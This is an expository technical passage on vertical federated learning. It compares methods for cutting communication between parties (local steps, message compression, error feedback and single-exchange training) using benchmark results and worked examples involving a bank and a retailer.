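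Comparing the methods at the same number of exchanges would have made little sense here, because SplitNN would have had to stop after one training step. In other cases, the fairer of the two measures depends on the connection. The most informative comparison shows accuracy at every level of communication. The FedOnce paper also makes this comparison, by continuing with ordinary SplitNN training after the first exchange. This combination was more accurate than SplitNN alone or SecureBoost throughout.

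Comparisons between methods that add noise should hold the privacy budget ε fixed. On handwritten digits with ε = 2, FedOnce reached 81 to 83 per cent accuracy, depending on which party had the labels, and a competing version reached 40 to 50 per cent. With ε = 8, FedOnce reached 89 to 91 per cent and the competing version 85 to 86 per cent. The two versions differ only in how they account for the privacy loss across parties, so FedOnce's tighter calculation raised accuracy by more than 30 points under the strict budget and about four under the loose one. The budgets being compared should also protect the same thing. In these tests the guarantee covers the finished model, and the label holder, whom the other parties trust, sees the embeddings without any noise. A method that applied the same ε to its messages would offer a different kind of protection.

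One method is better than another overall if it is at least as accurate, requires no more communication and reveals no more, and is better in at least one of these respects. Otherwise the choice depends on what the companies care about. Few experiments can show that a method is better overall, because most hold one quantity fixed, measure a second and leave out the third. The equal-byte comparison above, for example, doesn't count the extra size of SecureBoost's encrypted messages, which favors SecureBoost, but it also leaves out the fact that SecureBoost protects its messages and FedOnce in that form does not.

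### When the label holder already has the good features

The potential gain in accuracy depends on which party has the informative columns. *Practical Vertical Federated Learning with Unsupervised Representation Learning* varies this on two datasets, one for recognising phishing websites and one for estimating a position inside a building. For each dataset, the researchers trained a boosted-tree model to rank the features by importance and marked the top ones as dominant. They gave a randomly chosen share α of the dominant features to the label holder and the rest to the other party, then distributed the remaining features so that both parties had the same number. The label holder has none of the dominant features at α = 0 and all of them at α = 1. The pooled baseline uses every column at every α, so only the division changes.

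FedOnce helped most when α was close to 0. When α was close to 1, the label holder's own model was competitive with the pooled one, and the researchers conclude that federated learning is unnecessary in that case. In the earlier invented table, raising α corresponds to moving the bank from the second column to the first.

The result gives a bank some reason for caution. The bank already has income, debts and repayment history, which are presumably among the best predictors of default, so it may be nearer to α = 1 than to α = 0. It cannot easily check this beforehand. The researchers ranked the features with all the columns and labels in one place, and the example with *Z* and *N* shows that testing the retailer's columns separately may give the wrong answer.

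Unequal features may also affect some training methods more than others. In VertiBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues cite, some methods became less accurate when one party had much better features, while SplitNN and a boosted-tree system remained stable.

### Few customers in common

A shortage of aligned samples limits accuracy in a different way. However good the retailer's columns are, the bank can learn to use them only from customers it shares with the retailer. In *Proto-EVFL*, Guo, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied cases with only 200, 600 or 1,000 aligned samples. In their tests, 200 samples are between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent of the dataset. Only the aligned samples have labels, but Proto-EVFL also uses each party's many unmatched records to improve the local models.

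The method relies on class prototypes. A prototype is a typical embedding for one class, such as defaulters, and the active party keeps a separate set for every party because their features differ. In each round it sends the prototypes out, and each party compares its unmatched records with them. For a record with embedding *f*, the probability of belonging to class *z* is

$$\pi(z\mid f)=\frac{p_z\,e^{\mu_z\cdot f}}{\sum_{z'}p_{z'}\,e^{\mu_{z'}\cdot f}},$$

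where $\mu_z$ is the prototype and $p_z$ the estimated share of the class. If 90 per cent of customers repay, a record with a similarity of 2 to the defaulters' prototype and 1 to the other still counts as a probable repayer, with a probability of 77 per cent. The party adjusts its local model to bring records closer to their likely prototypes. It also does the reverse and makes sure that every prototype has some records nearby, since otherwise the rare classes might end up with none. It then sends the embeddings of its aligned samples to the active party, which weights the parties' contributions, trains the classifier on the labels and updates the prototypes. No gradients go back.

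The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ModelNet-10, a dataset of ten kinds of objects such as beds and chairs, with the data divided among four parties.

| Aligned samples | Local-only | Ordinary vertical training | Proto-EVFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 81.6 |
| 600 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| 1,000 | 75.3 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

A model trained on the full dataset with everyone's features reached 84.9 per cent. With 200 aligned samples, ordinary vertical training thus achieved a quarter of the available gain and Proto-EVFL about four fifths. Proto-EVFL's advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 10.6 points to 5.9 as the number of aligned samples grows, which one would expect if the unmatched records make up for missing matches.

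Unmatched records can also reduce accuracy. With 200 aligned samples, accuracy fell to 76.2 per cent when Guo and colleagues removed the prototype learning, and to 48.2 per cent when they kept it but compared records with prototypes in only one direction. Assigning unmatched records to the wrong classes seems to be worse than not using them.

The results on tables of personal data are less impressive. On the income data, Proto-EVFL scored 75.8, 77.9 and 79.2 per cent with 200, 600 and 1,000 aligned samples, compared with 74.8, 75.4 and 76.9 for FedHSSL, an earlier method that also uses unmatched records. If the test set has the same mix as the full data, predicting the lower income group for everyone would score 76.1. On credit-card data, Proto-EVFL scored 78.0, 81.1 and 82.4, against 60.4, 75.7 and 78.2 for FedHSSL. Guo and colleagues gave all methods the same network and settings, which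 may suit one method better than another, so part of the large gap on credit-card data at 200 samples could be due to tuning.

With 200 aligned samples, Proto-EVFL took an average of 10.75 rounds over four datasets to reach its best accuracy, compared with 11 for ordinary training, 32.25 for FedHSSL and 123.5 for another method. It also needed the fewest rounds with 600 and 1,000 samples. A round here is larger than an exchange for one batch, because each party first trains locally for several epochs and then sends the embeddings of all its aligned samples. Proto-EVFL therefore improves on the accuracy of ordinary training but barely reduces the number of rounds. The improvement depends on the parties trusting the label holder with embeddings without added noise, since even modest noise reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training.

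### Public data cut into pieces

Every experiment in this section used one dataset that researchers divided among simulated parties, and the way they divided it determined how weak the local-only baseline was. In one FedOnce test, the researchers divided 5,000 features among 10 to 200 parties. As the number of parties rose, FedOnce's accuracy stayed about the same, while that of the local-only models fell rapidly because each party had fewer features, only 25 each with 200 parties. The apparent benefit of collaboration therefore grew because the researchers divided the data more finely.

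The problem is more obvious with images. The FedOnce researchers cut 28 by 28 pixel pictures into quarters and gave one to each of four parties. No company holds just a quarter of a handwritten digit, and a quarter is of little use without the others, whereas a bank's records are useful by themselves. Even NUS-WIDE, which the FedOnce paper lists as a real-world federated dataset, consists of five numerical descriptions of the same photographs, one for each party. Such tests can show how close a method comes to pooled training, but not how far local-only training falls short of pooled training for two actual companies, whose records may be wrongly matched or come from different years.

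The reviews suggest that this is normal in the field. Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning: A Structured Literature Review*, analysed 136 articles and judged the field to be in its early stages. The methods they list for reducing communication were tested on familiar public datasets, including handwritten digits, credit-card defaults and intensive-care records. Wu and colleagues compared 23 representative algorithms, all of which covered evenly divided features and perfectly matched records. Nine also covered uneven features, six partial matches and two approximate matches, but none could handle parties without any shared identifier. Some benchmarks are more realistic, such as FedAds, which Wu and colleagues describe as a real-world test for partly matched advertising data.

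Wu and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are not ready for widespread deployment. They base their claim that few systems are in real use on earlier reviews, including the one by Khan and colleagues, so the two reviews are not independent evidence on this point. The growing number of commercial projects in the survey by Liu and colleagues does not show how much accuracy any of them gained.

Even a company willing to publish its results could report only some of the comparisons. The bank can test its local-only model and the joint model on the same new customers, but it cannot measure the pooled baseline because it cannot pool the data. Researchers who want to measure the loss against pooled training therefore have to start with data that is already in one place.

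## Fewer and smaller messages: training on stale or compressed information

When the retailer reused its old factors for a second step, it computed a gradient of 0.231 instead of 0.174. Several training methods tolerate errors of this kind because they let the parties skip exchanges. Others keep every exchange but shorten the messages by rounding the embeddings or sending only parts of them. Either way, the parties train on slightly wrong information. The loss of accuracy depends on how quickly the errors grow and whether later messages correct them.

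### Several local steps per exchange

In 2019, Liu and colleagues proposed the basic method for skipping exchanges, federated stochastic block coordinate descent (FedBCD). The parties draw a batch of aligned samples and make one ordinary exchange. Each party then updates its own weights Q times on this batch, as if nothing had changed at the other parties. They then draw a new batch and exchange again. If Q is 1, this is step-by-step training.

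During the local steps, the bank can recompute the loss whenever its own weights change, because it has the labels and the retailer's last contributions. The retailer has only the returned gradient and keeps reusing it. In a logistic regression, each of the retailer's local steps is therefore the previous one multiplied by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the retailer repeats the same step Q times.

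Suppose, for example, that each company has one feature and one weight, and that both features equal 1 for a single customer. The model predicts the sum of the two weights, and the true value is 1. The loss is half the squared error, both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The first prediction is 0, so the retailer receives a gradient of −1 and reuses it, raising its weight by 0.1 in every local step. The bank uses its own updated weight but the retailer's initial output of 0, so its steps shrink from 0.1 to 0.09, 0.081 and so on.

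| Steps | Bank's weight | Retailer's weight | Prediction after one exchange | Prediction with an exchange at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.500 | 0.910 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 1.000 | 1.651 | 0.893 |
| 13 | 0.746 | 1.300 | 2.046 | 0.945 |

After five steps, exchanging once leaves the companies closer to the true value than exchanging five times. Neither allows for the other's progress, so together they move faster in the right direction. By the tenth step, this has taken them well past the true value. After 13 steps, the prediction is further off than at the start, and training diverges because every new exchange multiplies the error by about −1.05. A smaller step size delays the problem. With a step size of 0.01, fifty local steps bring the prediction to 0.895. The result depends roughly on the product of Q and the step size.

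This product also appears in Liu and colleagues' convergence theorem. For *K* parties, *T* local steps in total and batches of *S* records, they prove that

$$\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla \mathcal L_r\|^2\le\frac{2(\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L^*)}{\eta T}+2\eta^2(K+3)\,Q^2\sum_{k}L_k^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{S}+2K\frac{\sigma^2}{S}.$$

The left side is the average squared length of the gradient. On the right, $\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L^*$ is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss, σ² measures how much gradients vary between batches, and $L_k$ limits how fast party *k*'s gradient can change as the weights move. In Q local steps, the weights can drift by a distance proportional to ηQ, so a gradient based on the old weights may be wrong by up to $L_k$ times that distance. The bound contains Q² because it includes the square of this error. The theorem also requires a step size below a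 limit proportional to 1/Q.

If the step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, while Q and the batch size both grow as $\sqrt T$, every term on the right is of order $1/\sqrt T$. This is the same order as for step-by-step training, but the parties need only $T/Q$ exchanges, which is of order $\sqrt T$. If all constants are 1, training for 10,000 steps would take 100 exchanges instead of 10,000. However, each batch would have to contain 100 records, so the retailer would still send 10,000 embeddings, as many as in step-by-step training with one record per batch. The parties would also have to do more computing.

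Fu and colleagues object that the proof treats gradients computed from stale information as unbiased (correct on average) and so misses some of the harm that local steps do. Their own proof, for a related method, instead requires that the angle between the stale gradient and the fresh one for the same batch always stay below 90 degrees by some margin. In the example with two weights, this holds only until the prediction passes 1, after which the stale gradient points the wrong way.

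Liu and colleagues tested FedBCD on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, by using the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They divided 714 features, computed from 17 clinical variables, between two parties and trained a logistic regression on 17,903 stays. To reach an AUC of 84 per cent, the parties needed 334 exchanges with one local step per exchange, 71 with five steps (Q = 5) and 52 with 50 steps (Q = 50). Most of the reduction came from the first four extra steps. Training was only slightly slower with five or seventeen parties. A version in which the parties took turns instead of updating at the same time needed about as many exchanges at Q = 5 and Q = 50 but took twice as long to run.

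In the tests on NUS-WIDE, the collection of photographs, one party had image features and the other had text tags and the labels. Training reached an AUC of 83.7 per cent in the fewest exchanges with Q = 15 local steps, and never reached it with 25, 50 or 100.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added a proximal term, which pulls the weights back towards their values at the last exchange. Each local gradient becomes

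$$g+\mu(\theta-\theta_{\text{last}}),$$

where μ sets the strength of the pull. In the example with two weights, μ = 1 would prevent the first exchange from taking the prediction beyond 1.5, however many local steps followed, and training would converge. On NUS-WIDE, the researchers used μ = 0.1 and obtained a higher AUC than without the term at each of the three large values of Q.

### Reusing old messages more carefully

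A proximal term limits how far the weights can move, but the parties still take all their local steps on one batch, so their weights may overfit to it. In Fu and colleagues' system, CELU-VFL, each party stores the messages from the last few batches and takes its local steps on them in rotation. With five stored batches, a party that has just used one cannot use it again in the next four steps. Each party discards a batch after a set number of uses or when the batch becomes too old.

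The system also gives less weight to records whose messages are out of date. In each local step, the retailer recomputes its embedding for every customer in the batch and measures the angle between the new embedding and the one it originally sent. The cosine of this angle is the customer's weight in the update. If the embedding has moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the weight is 0.8. If it has moved to (0.28, 0.96), the cosine is only 0.28. With a threshold of 60 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, the retailer would ignore this customer in the current step. The bank does the same with the returned gradients, which it can recompute from its own current model. Measuring the error in the weight gradient directly would require a new exchange, but Fu and colleagues show that, for a single fully connected layer, the angle between the old and new messages agrees with the angle between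 the corresponding weight gradients.

They tested the system on Criteo, a public dataset of 41 million training records on advertising clicks. Step-by-step training needed 31,540 exchanges to reach the target AUC. The number fell to 14,000 when the parties used each batch up to three times and to 12,767 with up to five uses, but allowing eight saved only 34 more exchanges. With five uses per batch, rotating among five stored batches required 22 per cent fewer exchanges than repeating the same batch. Adding the weights reduced exchanges by another 22 to 24 per cent. Most old messages were still fairly reliable, with more than 90 per cent of the cosines above 0.5 even while the model was changing quickly.

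With the parties' two servers connected at 300 megabits per second, CELU-VFL reached the target on Criteo about 2.5 times as fast as step-by-step training. It was about 1.3 times as fast on Avazu, another advertising dataset, and 4.8 to 6.3 times as fast on data from the technology company Tencent, where FedBCD was 2 to 2.7 times slower than CELU-VFL. On Criteo, FedBCD with five steps per exchange was ahead of step-by-step training at first but later lost nearly all of its lead. With eight steps, it failed to converge. Fu and colleagues explain that gradients shrink as the model approaches an optimum, so errors of a given size affect them more.

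Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PASTA*, saw the same pattern. The training loss of FedBCD fell at first, started to oscillate after about five passes over the data and oscillated more strongly after fifteen. Changing the learning rate didn't cure this. They therefore reduce the amount of staleness as training goes on. After *e* passes, the limit is

$$s_{e+1}=\frac{s_{\max}}{\sqrt e}.$$

The limit applies to the number of local steps per returned gradient multiplied by the number of batches of embeddings that a passive party has under way. With their usual setting of $s_{\max}=4$, it is 4 in the second pass, 2 in the fifth and 1 in the seventeenth. If the retailer has two batches under way when the limit is 4, it can take up to two local steps on each returned gradient.

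As in PubSub-VFL, the parties keep several batches under way so that they can compute while messages travel. If the bank runs out of work, it requests more batches by attaching a signal to the gradient it returns, and if embeddings pile up, it requests fewer. The retailer sends more only if it has had time to spare. This lets the parties adjust to a slow connection without measuring it.

The reported 1.8 to 4.6 times speed-up in training depends heavily on latency. In simulations with ten seconds of latency, PASTA reached its target accuracy 3.2 to 4.6 times as fast as step-by-step training on four datasets, while FedBCD was 1.1 to 2.3 times as fast. On handwritten digits, PASTA's speed-up fell to 2.7 times at one second and 2.0 times at half a second. At 50 milliseconds, the latency assumed for the bank and the retailer, PASTA was slightly slower than step-by-step training. The researchers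 also tested it on four processors joined by real network connections, with passive parties limited to 100, 50 and 5 megabits per second. In this test, PASTA took 1,922 seconds to reach 76 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 3,431 seconds for FedBCD and 7,766 for step-by-step training.

How much staleness a model tolerates also depends on how the server combines the embeddings. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that with a fixed rule, raising $s_{\max}$ from 2 to 12 lowered accuracy on pictures of clothes from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent and the speed-up from 4.3 to 1.3 times. With a trainable model, accuracy stayed between 90.2 and 90.6 per cent, and the speed-up never fell below 3.2 times.

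Useless features can add to the problem, since repeated steps on the same records may fit random patterns in those features. A party can reduce this risk by removing features whose weights are still close to zero after an initial period of training.

### Rounding and shortening the embeddings

The simplest way to shorten a message is to round the numbers in it. *Integer Is Enough* (Qiu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) rounds every entry of an embedding to the nearest integer, so that each takes up 8 bits instead of 32. However, a small change in the weights usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, so its derivative in the backward calculation is zero and the local model would learn nothing. The paper therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which means that the retailer applies the returned gradient as though it had never rounded. If it rounds 2.3 to 2 and receives a gradient of −0.27, it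 treats −0.27 as the gradient for 2.3.

In Qiu and colleagues' tests on images split between two parties, rounding made little difference to accuracy. With embeddings of 16 numbers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.3 per cent without rounding, 75.7 per cent with it, and 70.1 per cent when they reduced every entry to a single bit. The largest loss from rounding was 1.2 points, with embeddings of eight numbers. The local models can presumably adapt by producing larger numbers, for which a rounding error of at most one half matters less. Qiu and colleagues also bound the effect of rounding on the prediction in terms of how steeply the prediction changes with each entry, but they do not prove that training converges.

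This method makes embeddings four times smaller but leaves the returned gradients unchanged. An embedding entry and its gradient together shrink from 64 bits to 40, which would reduce the bank's and the retailer's traffic from 1.02 GB per pass to 0.64 GB.

Castiglia, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Compressed-VFL*, combine compression with local steps. In their method, C-VFL, each party sends compressed embeddings to the server, which forwards them to all the other parties along with its combining model. Every party then takes Q local steps. They tested three compressors. Scalar quantisation rounds each entry to one of a few levels, such as four levels at two bits per entry. Vector quantisation rounds each pair of entries to a point on a hexagonal grid. Top-*k* sparsification sends only the *k* entries with the largest absolute values and replaces the rest with zeros.

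On MIMIC-III, with four parties and ten local steps per exchange, reaching an F1 score of 0.4 required sending 3,830 MB without compression and 233 MB with two-bit scalar quantisation. The data sent fell by a factor of 16.4, close to the factor of 16 expected from using 2 bits instead of 32, so compression hardly changed the number of exchanges. The highest F1 scores were 0.448 without compression and 0.441 with it, a difference within the variation between runs.

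Accuracy fell more on images and depended heavily on the choice of compressor. These are the models' highest accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 and on the three-dimensional objects of ModelNet-10.

| | CIFAR-10, 2 bits | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ModelNet-10, 2 bits | ModelNet-10, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression (32 bits) | 73.2 | 73.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Scalar quantisation | 65.2 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
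| Vector quantisation | 71.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Top-*k* | 66.0 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 83.5 |

With two bits per entry, vector quantisation lost less than two points on both datasets, while scalar quantisation lost eight or nine. On CIFAR-10, vector quantisation needed 0.68 GB to reach 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 7.69 GB without compression.

To achieve these savings, C-VFL requires every party to have the labels, which many companies would reject. Castiglia and colleagues consider this acceptable for low-risk tasks and give credit scores as an example, but a bank might object to giving a retailer its list of defaulters. When the labels are private, Castiglia and colleagues suggest Liu and colleagues' method of calculating gradients, which works for some types of model.

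### How compression errors affect training

In horizontal learning, the participants compress gradients, and random errors in them tend to cancel out when the server adds them up. In vertical learning, the errors pass through the loss function first. Suppose a customer's true score is 1.0 and a compressor turns it into 0 or 2 with equal probability. The compressed score is correct on average, but the logistic function turns 0 into a default probability of 0.50 and 2 into 0.88. These average 0.69, whereas the correct probability is 0.73, and averaging over many repetitions would not remove the difference.

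Castiglia and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient in C-VFL is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\mathcal E,$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the average squared compression error. In the full bound, Q² multiplies the compression error, so taking more local steps on distorted embeddings may make the distortion more harmful. If the error stays constant, the bound stops improving at some point, however long training continues. To keep the usual rate, the error must also shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. For scalar quantisation this is a mild requirement. Every extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter, so one more bit is enough for a sixteenfold increase in *T*. For top-*k*, the parties would eventually have to send nearly the whole embedding.

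Error feedback removes this requirement. Valdeira, Xavier and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-efficient Vertical Federated Learning via Compressed Error Feedback*, have the sender and the receiver keep the same running estimate *G* of each embedding *h*. The sender compresses only the difference between the current embedding and the estimate, and both sides add the result to the estimate:

$$G_{t+1}=G_t+C(h_{t+1}-G_t).$$

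If the embedding is (4, 2, 1) and the compressor sends only the largest entry, direct compression gives the server (4, 0, 0) every time. With error feedback, the server's estimate after the first message is also (4, 0, 0). The remaining difference is (0, 2, 1), so the second message sends the 2 and the third sends the 1, which makes the estimate exact. During training the embedding keeps changing, but it changes less as the model converges, so the estimate can catch up.

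Valdeira and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, the average squared gradient in their method, EF-VFL, falls in proportion to 1/*T*, even if the amount of compression stays constant. Uncompressed training has the same rate but better constants, because the EF-VFL proof lowers the maximum step size as compression increases. Sending 1 per cent of the entries instead of 10 lowers it roughly tenfold. The number of exchanges in the bound may therefore rise about as fast as the messages shrink, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that the parties send less data.

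The evidence for a saving comes from the experiments. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after the same number of passes, with top-*k* compression and each image cut into quarters, one for each of four parties. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

| Share of entries sent | Digits, C-VFL | Digits, EF-VFL | CIFAR-100, C-VFL | CIFAR-100, EF-VFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
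| 10% | 77.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
| 1% | 35.7 | 91.1 | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| 0.1% | 25.7 | 82.4 | 11.6 | 36.4 |

Uncompressed training reached 91.6 per cent accuracy on the digits and 57.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. With error feedback, the parties could leave out 99 per cent of the entries and lose half a point on the first dataset and about three points on the second. Error feedback therefore allows heavier compression, but accuracy still fell much further when the parties left out 99.9 per cent.

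The parties need extra memory for the running estimates. For a million customers and embeddings of 128 numbers, the estimates for one passive party take up 512 MB on each side. The basic version of EF-VFL also requires all parties to have the labels. In a version that keeps the labels private, the server returns gradients based on its estimates, and training converges more slowly. On the digits, this version was still better than C-VFL with shared labels. The private-label version allows only one step per exchange. According to Valdeira and colleagues, a passive party needs the labels and the combining model to take several steps, because it has to recompute the loss after each one. FedBCD avoids this requirement by reusing the returned gradient, which is a cruder approximation.

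When labels were shared, error feedback worked well with two or four local steps per exchange. On CIFAR-10, it did better than uncompressed training after the same number of passes. Valdeira and colleagues suspect that compression limits the excessive movement that occurs when all parties update at once on stale information, as the bank and the retailer did in the example with two weights.

Beznosikov, Kormakov and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning*, deal with compression errors by changing the training problem itself. They consider models in which each party contributes a weighted sum of its features. The bank keeps a separate list *z* of the customers' scores and requires it to agree with the companies' actual contributions. Leaving out penalties on large weights, the problem becomes

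$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\;\max_u\;\Big[L(z,y)+u^{\top}\big(X_B\theta_B+X_R\theta_R-z\big)\Big].$$

The list *u* contains one number per customer, which weights any disagreement. The solution is a saddle point, a minimum over θ and *z* and a maximum over *u*. The retailer can compute its gradient, $X_R^{\top}u$, as soon as it receives *u*. The bank needs the retailer's contributions only to update *u*, by adding a multiple of the disagreement. An error in the retailer's message is therefore added to this update without passing through the logistic function. If the errors are zero on average, so is their effect on the gradient.

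The basic algorithm takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the point it reaches and uses them for the real step. Each iteration requires two exchanges, and each exchange covers all the customers instead of one batch. Let *M* be the product of the largest eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X$, which grows with the size of the data, and the smoothness constant of the loss. Ignoring constants and other terms, reaching error ε takes $M/\varepsilon$ iterations with gradient descent, $\sqrt{M/\varepsilon}$ with its accelerated version and $M^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ with the saddle-point method.

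For *M* = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the saddle-point method needs 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 exchanges, compared with about 3,200 exchanges for accelerated descent and ten million for ordinary descent. For ε = 0.001, the saddle-point method needs 200,000 exchanges, while accelerated descent needs about 32,000. The new formulation may save exchanges when a rough solution is enough, but these are worst-case figures for convex problems, and ε does not measure quite the same error in each method. The formulation's clearer advantage is that it makes compression easier to analyse.

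Wu, Liu and colleagues point out that compression cannot reduce latency. If the bank and the retailer compressed their messages sixteenfold in both directions, communication time for one pass would fall only from 473 seconds to 396. Taking five local steps per exchange without compression would reduce it to about 95 seconds, if training needed no extra steps. On a line of 10 megabits per second, communication would take 1,210 seconds, including 819 for transfer. Compression alone would save about two thirds of that total, and five local steps alone would save four fifths. Using both would reduce it to 88 seconds.

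### Whether fewer exchanges reduce accuracy

The experiments only partly support the idea that skipping exchanges makes a model less accurate, and the result depends on what the comparison holds constant.

If the number of exchanges is fixed, extra local steps often help. On MIMIC-III, the parties reached the target after 71 exchanges with Q = 5 and after 334 with Q = 1. But local steps can also do harm. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained FedBCD, with five steps per exchange, for as many passes as step-by-step training, so both methods used the same number of exchanges. On CIFAR-10, with a trainable combining model, FedBCD reached 81.1 per cent, compared with 79.4 per cent for step-by-step training. On NUS-WIDE, with a fixed rule for combining the embeddings, FedBCD reached 75.8 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for step-by-step training.

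A stricter comparison counts every local step. If stale information were as good as fresh information, reaching a given target would take the same total number of steps for any Q. The table gives these totals for four tests. Castiglia and colleagues report only training times, but the number of exchanges can be calculated from them because the simulation assumed 10 milliseconds of computing per step and a fixed latency. The totals for Criteo are upper limits, because CELU-VFL may discard a batch before using it the full number of times.

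| Test and target | Steps per exchange | Exchanges | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, AUC 84% (Liu and colleagues) | 1 | 334 | 334 |
| | 5 | 71 | 355 |
| | 50 | 52 | 2,600 |
| Digits, AUC 99.7% (Liu and colleagues) | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| MIMIC-III, F1 0.45 (Castiglia and colleagues) | 1 | 63,100 | 63,100 |
| | 10 | 4,660 | 46,600 |
| | 25 | 1,770 | 44,300 |
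| Criteo (Fu and colleagues) | 1 | 31,540 | 31,540 |
| | 3 | 14,000 | 42,000 |
| | 5 | 12,767 | 63,800 |
| | 8 | 12,733 | 101,900 |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, taking up to five local steps per exchange added almost no computing, but at Q = 50 the parties did nearly eight times as much as with step-by-step training. On Criteo, even using each batch three times increased total computing by up to a third. In Castiglia and colleagues' test, local steps seem to have worked better than steps on fresh information, but the results varied widely between runs, and the step size, which was fixed at 0.01, may explain the difference. If this was too small for step-by-step training, the faster movement on stale information would have made up for it, as it did in the first five steps of the example with two weights. Fu and colleagues chose the learning rate that suited step-by-step training and also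 used it for CELU-VFL, so their comparison favours step-by-step training.

Extra computing between exchanges may be worthwhile because it can shorten training. In Castiglia and colleagues' simulation with a latency of 200 milliseconds, training took 13,259 seconds with one step per exchange and 798 seconds with 25 steps. With a latency of one millisecond, the times were 695 and 445 seconds.

With too many local steps, the model never reaches the target, however long it trains. This happened to FedBCD at 25 steps on NUS-WIDE and at eight on Criteo, while 50 steps still worked on MIMIC-III. The limit depends on the data, the step size and how the parties reuse old messages. CELU-VFL converged on Criteo with eight uses per batch, where FedBCD had failed.

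The limit also depends on how accurate the model has to be. On Criteo, FedBCD with five steps per exchange was clearly faster than step-by-step training early on, but there was almost no difference by the time they reached the final target. Reports of how many exchanges a method saves are therefore hard to interpret unless they also give the highest accuracy that step-by-step training reached on the same data.

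## Training with a single exchange

Local steps make exchanges less frequent and compression makes them smaller, but the parties still have to stay connected until training ends. In single-exchange training, each passive party sends the embeddings of its aligned samples once and gets no gradients back. The bank and the retailer would need a connection for only a few seconds, and neither would have to wait for the other during training.

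A single exchange does not have to reduce accuracy. If the retailer sent its complete records, the bank could train the pooled model by itself. The companies want to avoid sharing complete records, so the retailer sends a summary instead. The argument for this is that the retailer can summarise its data without labels, that the summary still contains whatever helps to predict them, and that the bank can learn the rest alone because it has the labels. The second claim is the weak point, because the retailer has to decide what to leave out without knowing what the bank wants to predict.

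### What a summary made without labels can miss

Single-exchange training can easily handle some cases where the label depends entirely on the combination of the two companies' data. Suppose that each company has one bit (a 0 or a 1) for every customer, and that a customer defaults exactly when the two bits differ, a rule called exclusive-or. If the bits are like two fair coin tosses, neither company can predict defaults alone, since half of the customers default whichever value its own bit takes. But the retailer can send its bit to the bank, which then trains a small network on the two bits and its labels. Because the retailer's summary leaves nothing out, the retailer doesn't need to know how its bit helps predict defaults.

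Now suppose that the retailer has 100 independent bits per customer and may send only three numbers. Default depends on the bank's bit and the retailer's bit 17. The retailer cannot tell which of its bits matters, and none of them would correlate with default even if it had the labels. If it sends three bits chosen at random, it has a 3 per cent chance of including the right one, and otherwise the bank can only guess, so the average accuracy is 51.5 per cent. If it sends three different mixtures of all 100 bits, they account for about 3 per cent of the variation in bit 17. Packing many bits into the digits of one number would avoid the limit in theory, but they would be hard for a network to unpack.

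Returned gradients would solve the problem. Write +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, so that exclusive-or becomes multiplication and the label is $y=b\,r_{17}$, where *b* is the bank's bit. Let the retailer send one number *h*, a weighted sum of its bits, and let the bank predict *bh*. With half the squared error as the loss, the returned gradient for one customer is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\tfrac12(bh-y)^2=b\,(bh-y)=h-r_{17},$$

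because $b^2=1$. If all the retailer's weights start at 0, then *h* is 0 and the gradient is simply $-r_{17}$. The retailer multiplies it by each of its columns and averages over the customers. The result is −1 for column 17 and close to 0 for the other 99, so a single update finds the right bit. This works at once only because the bank's model already multiplies the two inputs. An ordinary network would first have to learn to do so, which would take more exchanges.

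Real features are rarely independent. If a hundred kinds of purchase all vary with a few habits, three numbers may contain most of the information in the retailer's data, including the part that predicts default. Whether single-exchange training works therefore depends partly on the data, and results on one kind of data may not apply to another.

### Random targets in place of labels

The FedOnce method from *Practical Vertical Federated Learning with Unsupervised Representation Learning* trains the retailer's local model to match random points. The retailer draws one random point per customer, each a list of *d* numbers, and then alternates between two operations. It assigns the points to the customers so that each point lies as close as possible to the embedding of its customer, and it adjusts the local model to bring the embeddings closer still. With *X* for the retailer's features, *C*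 for the list of random points and *P* for a reordering of that list, it minimises

$$\min_{P,\theta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\,\big\|G(X;\theta)-PC\big\|^2.$$

Suppose two customers have embeddings of 0.2 and 0.9 and targets of 0.8 and 0.1. The squared distances add up to 1.00. If the retailer swaps the targets, the sum falls to 0.02, and the model needs only a small adjustment. Finding the best assignment for all customers would take too long, so the retailer finds the best one within each batch.

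The targets contain no information about the customers, but each customer has a different one, which stops the model from giving everybody the same embedding. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it can match the targets most easily if similar customers end up close together. Each embedding therefore uses *d* numbers to describe how a customer differs from the retailer's other customers.

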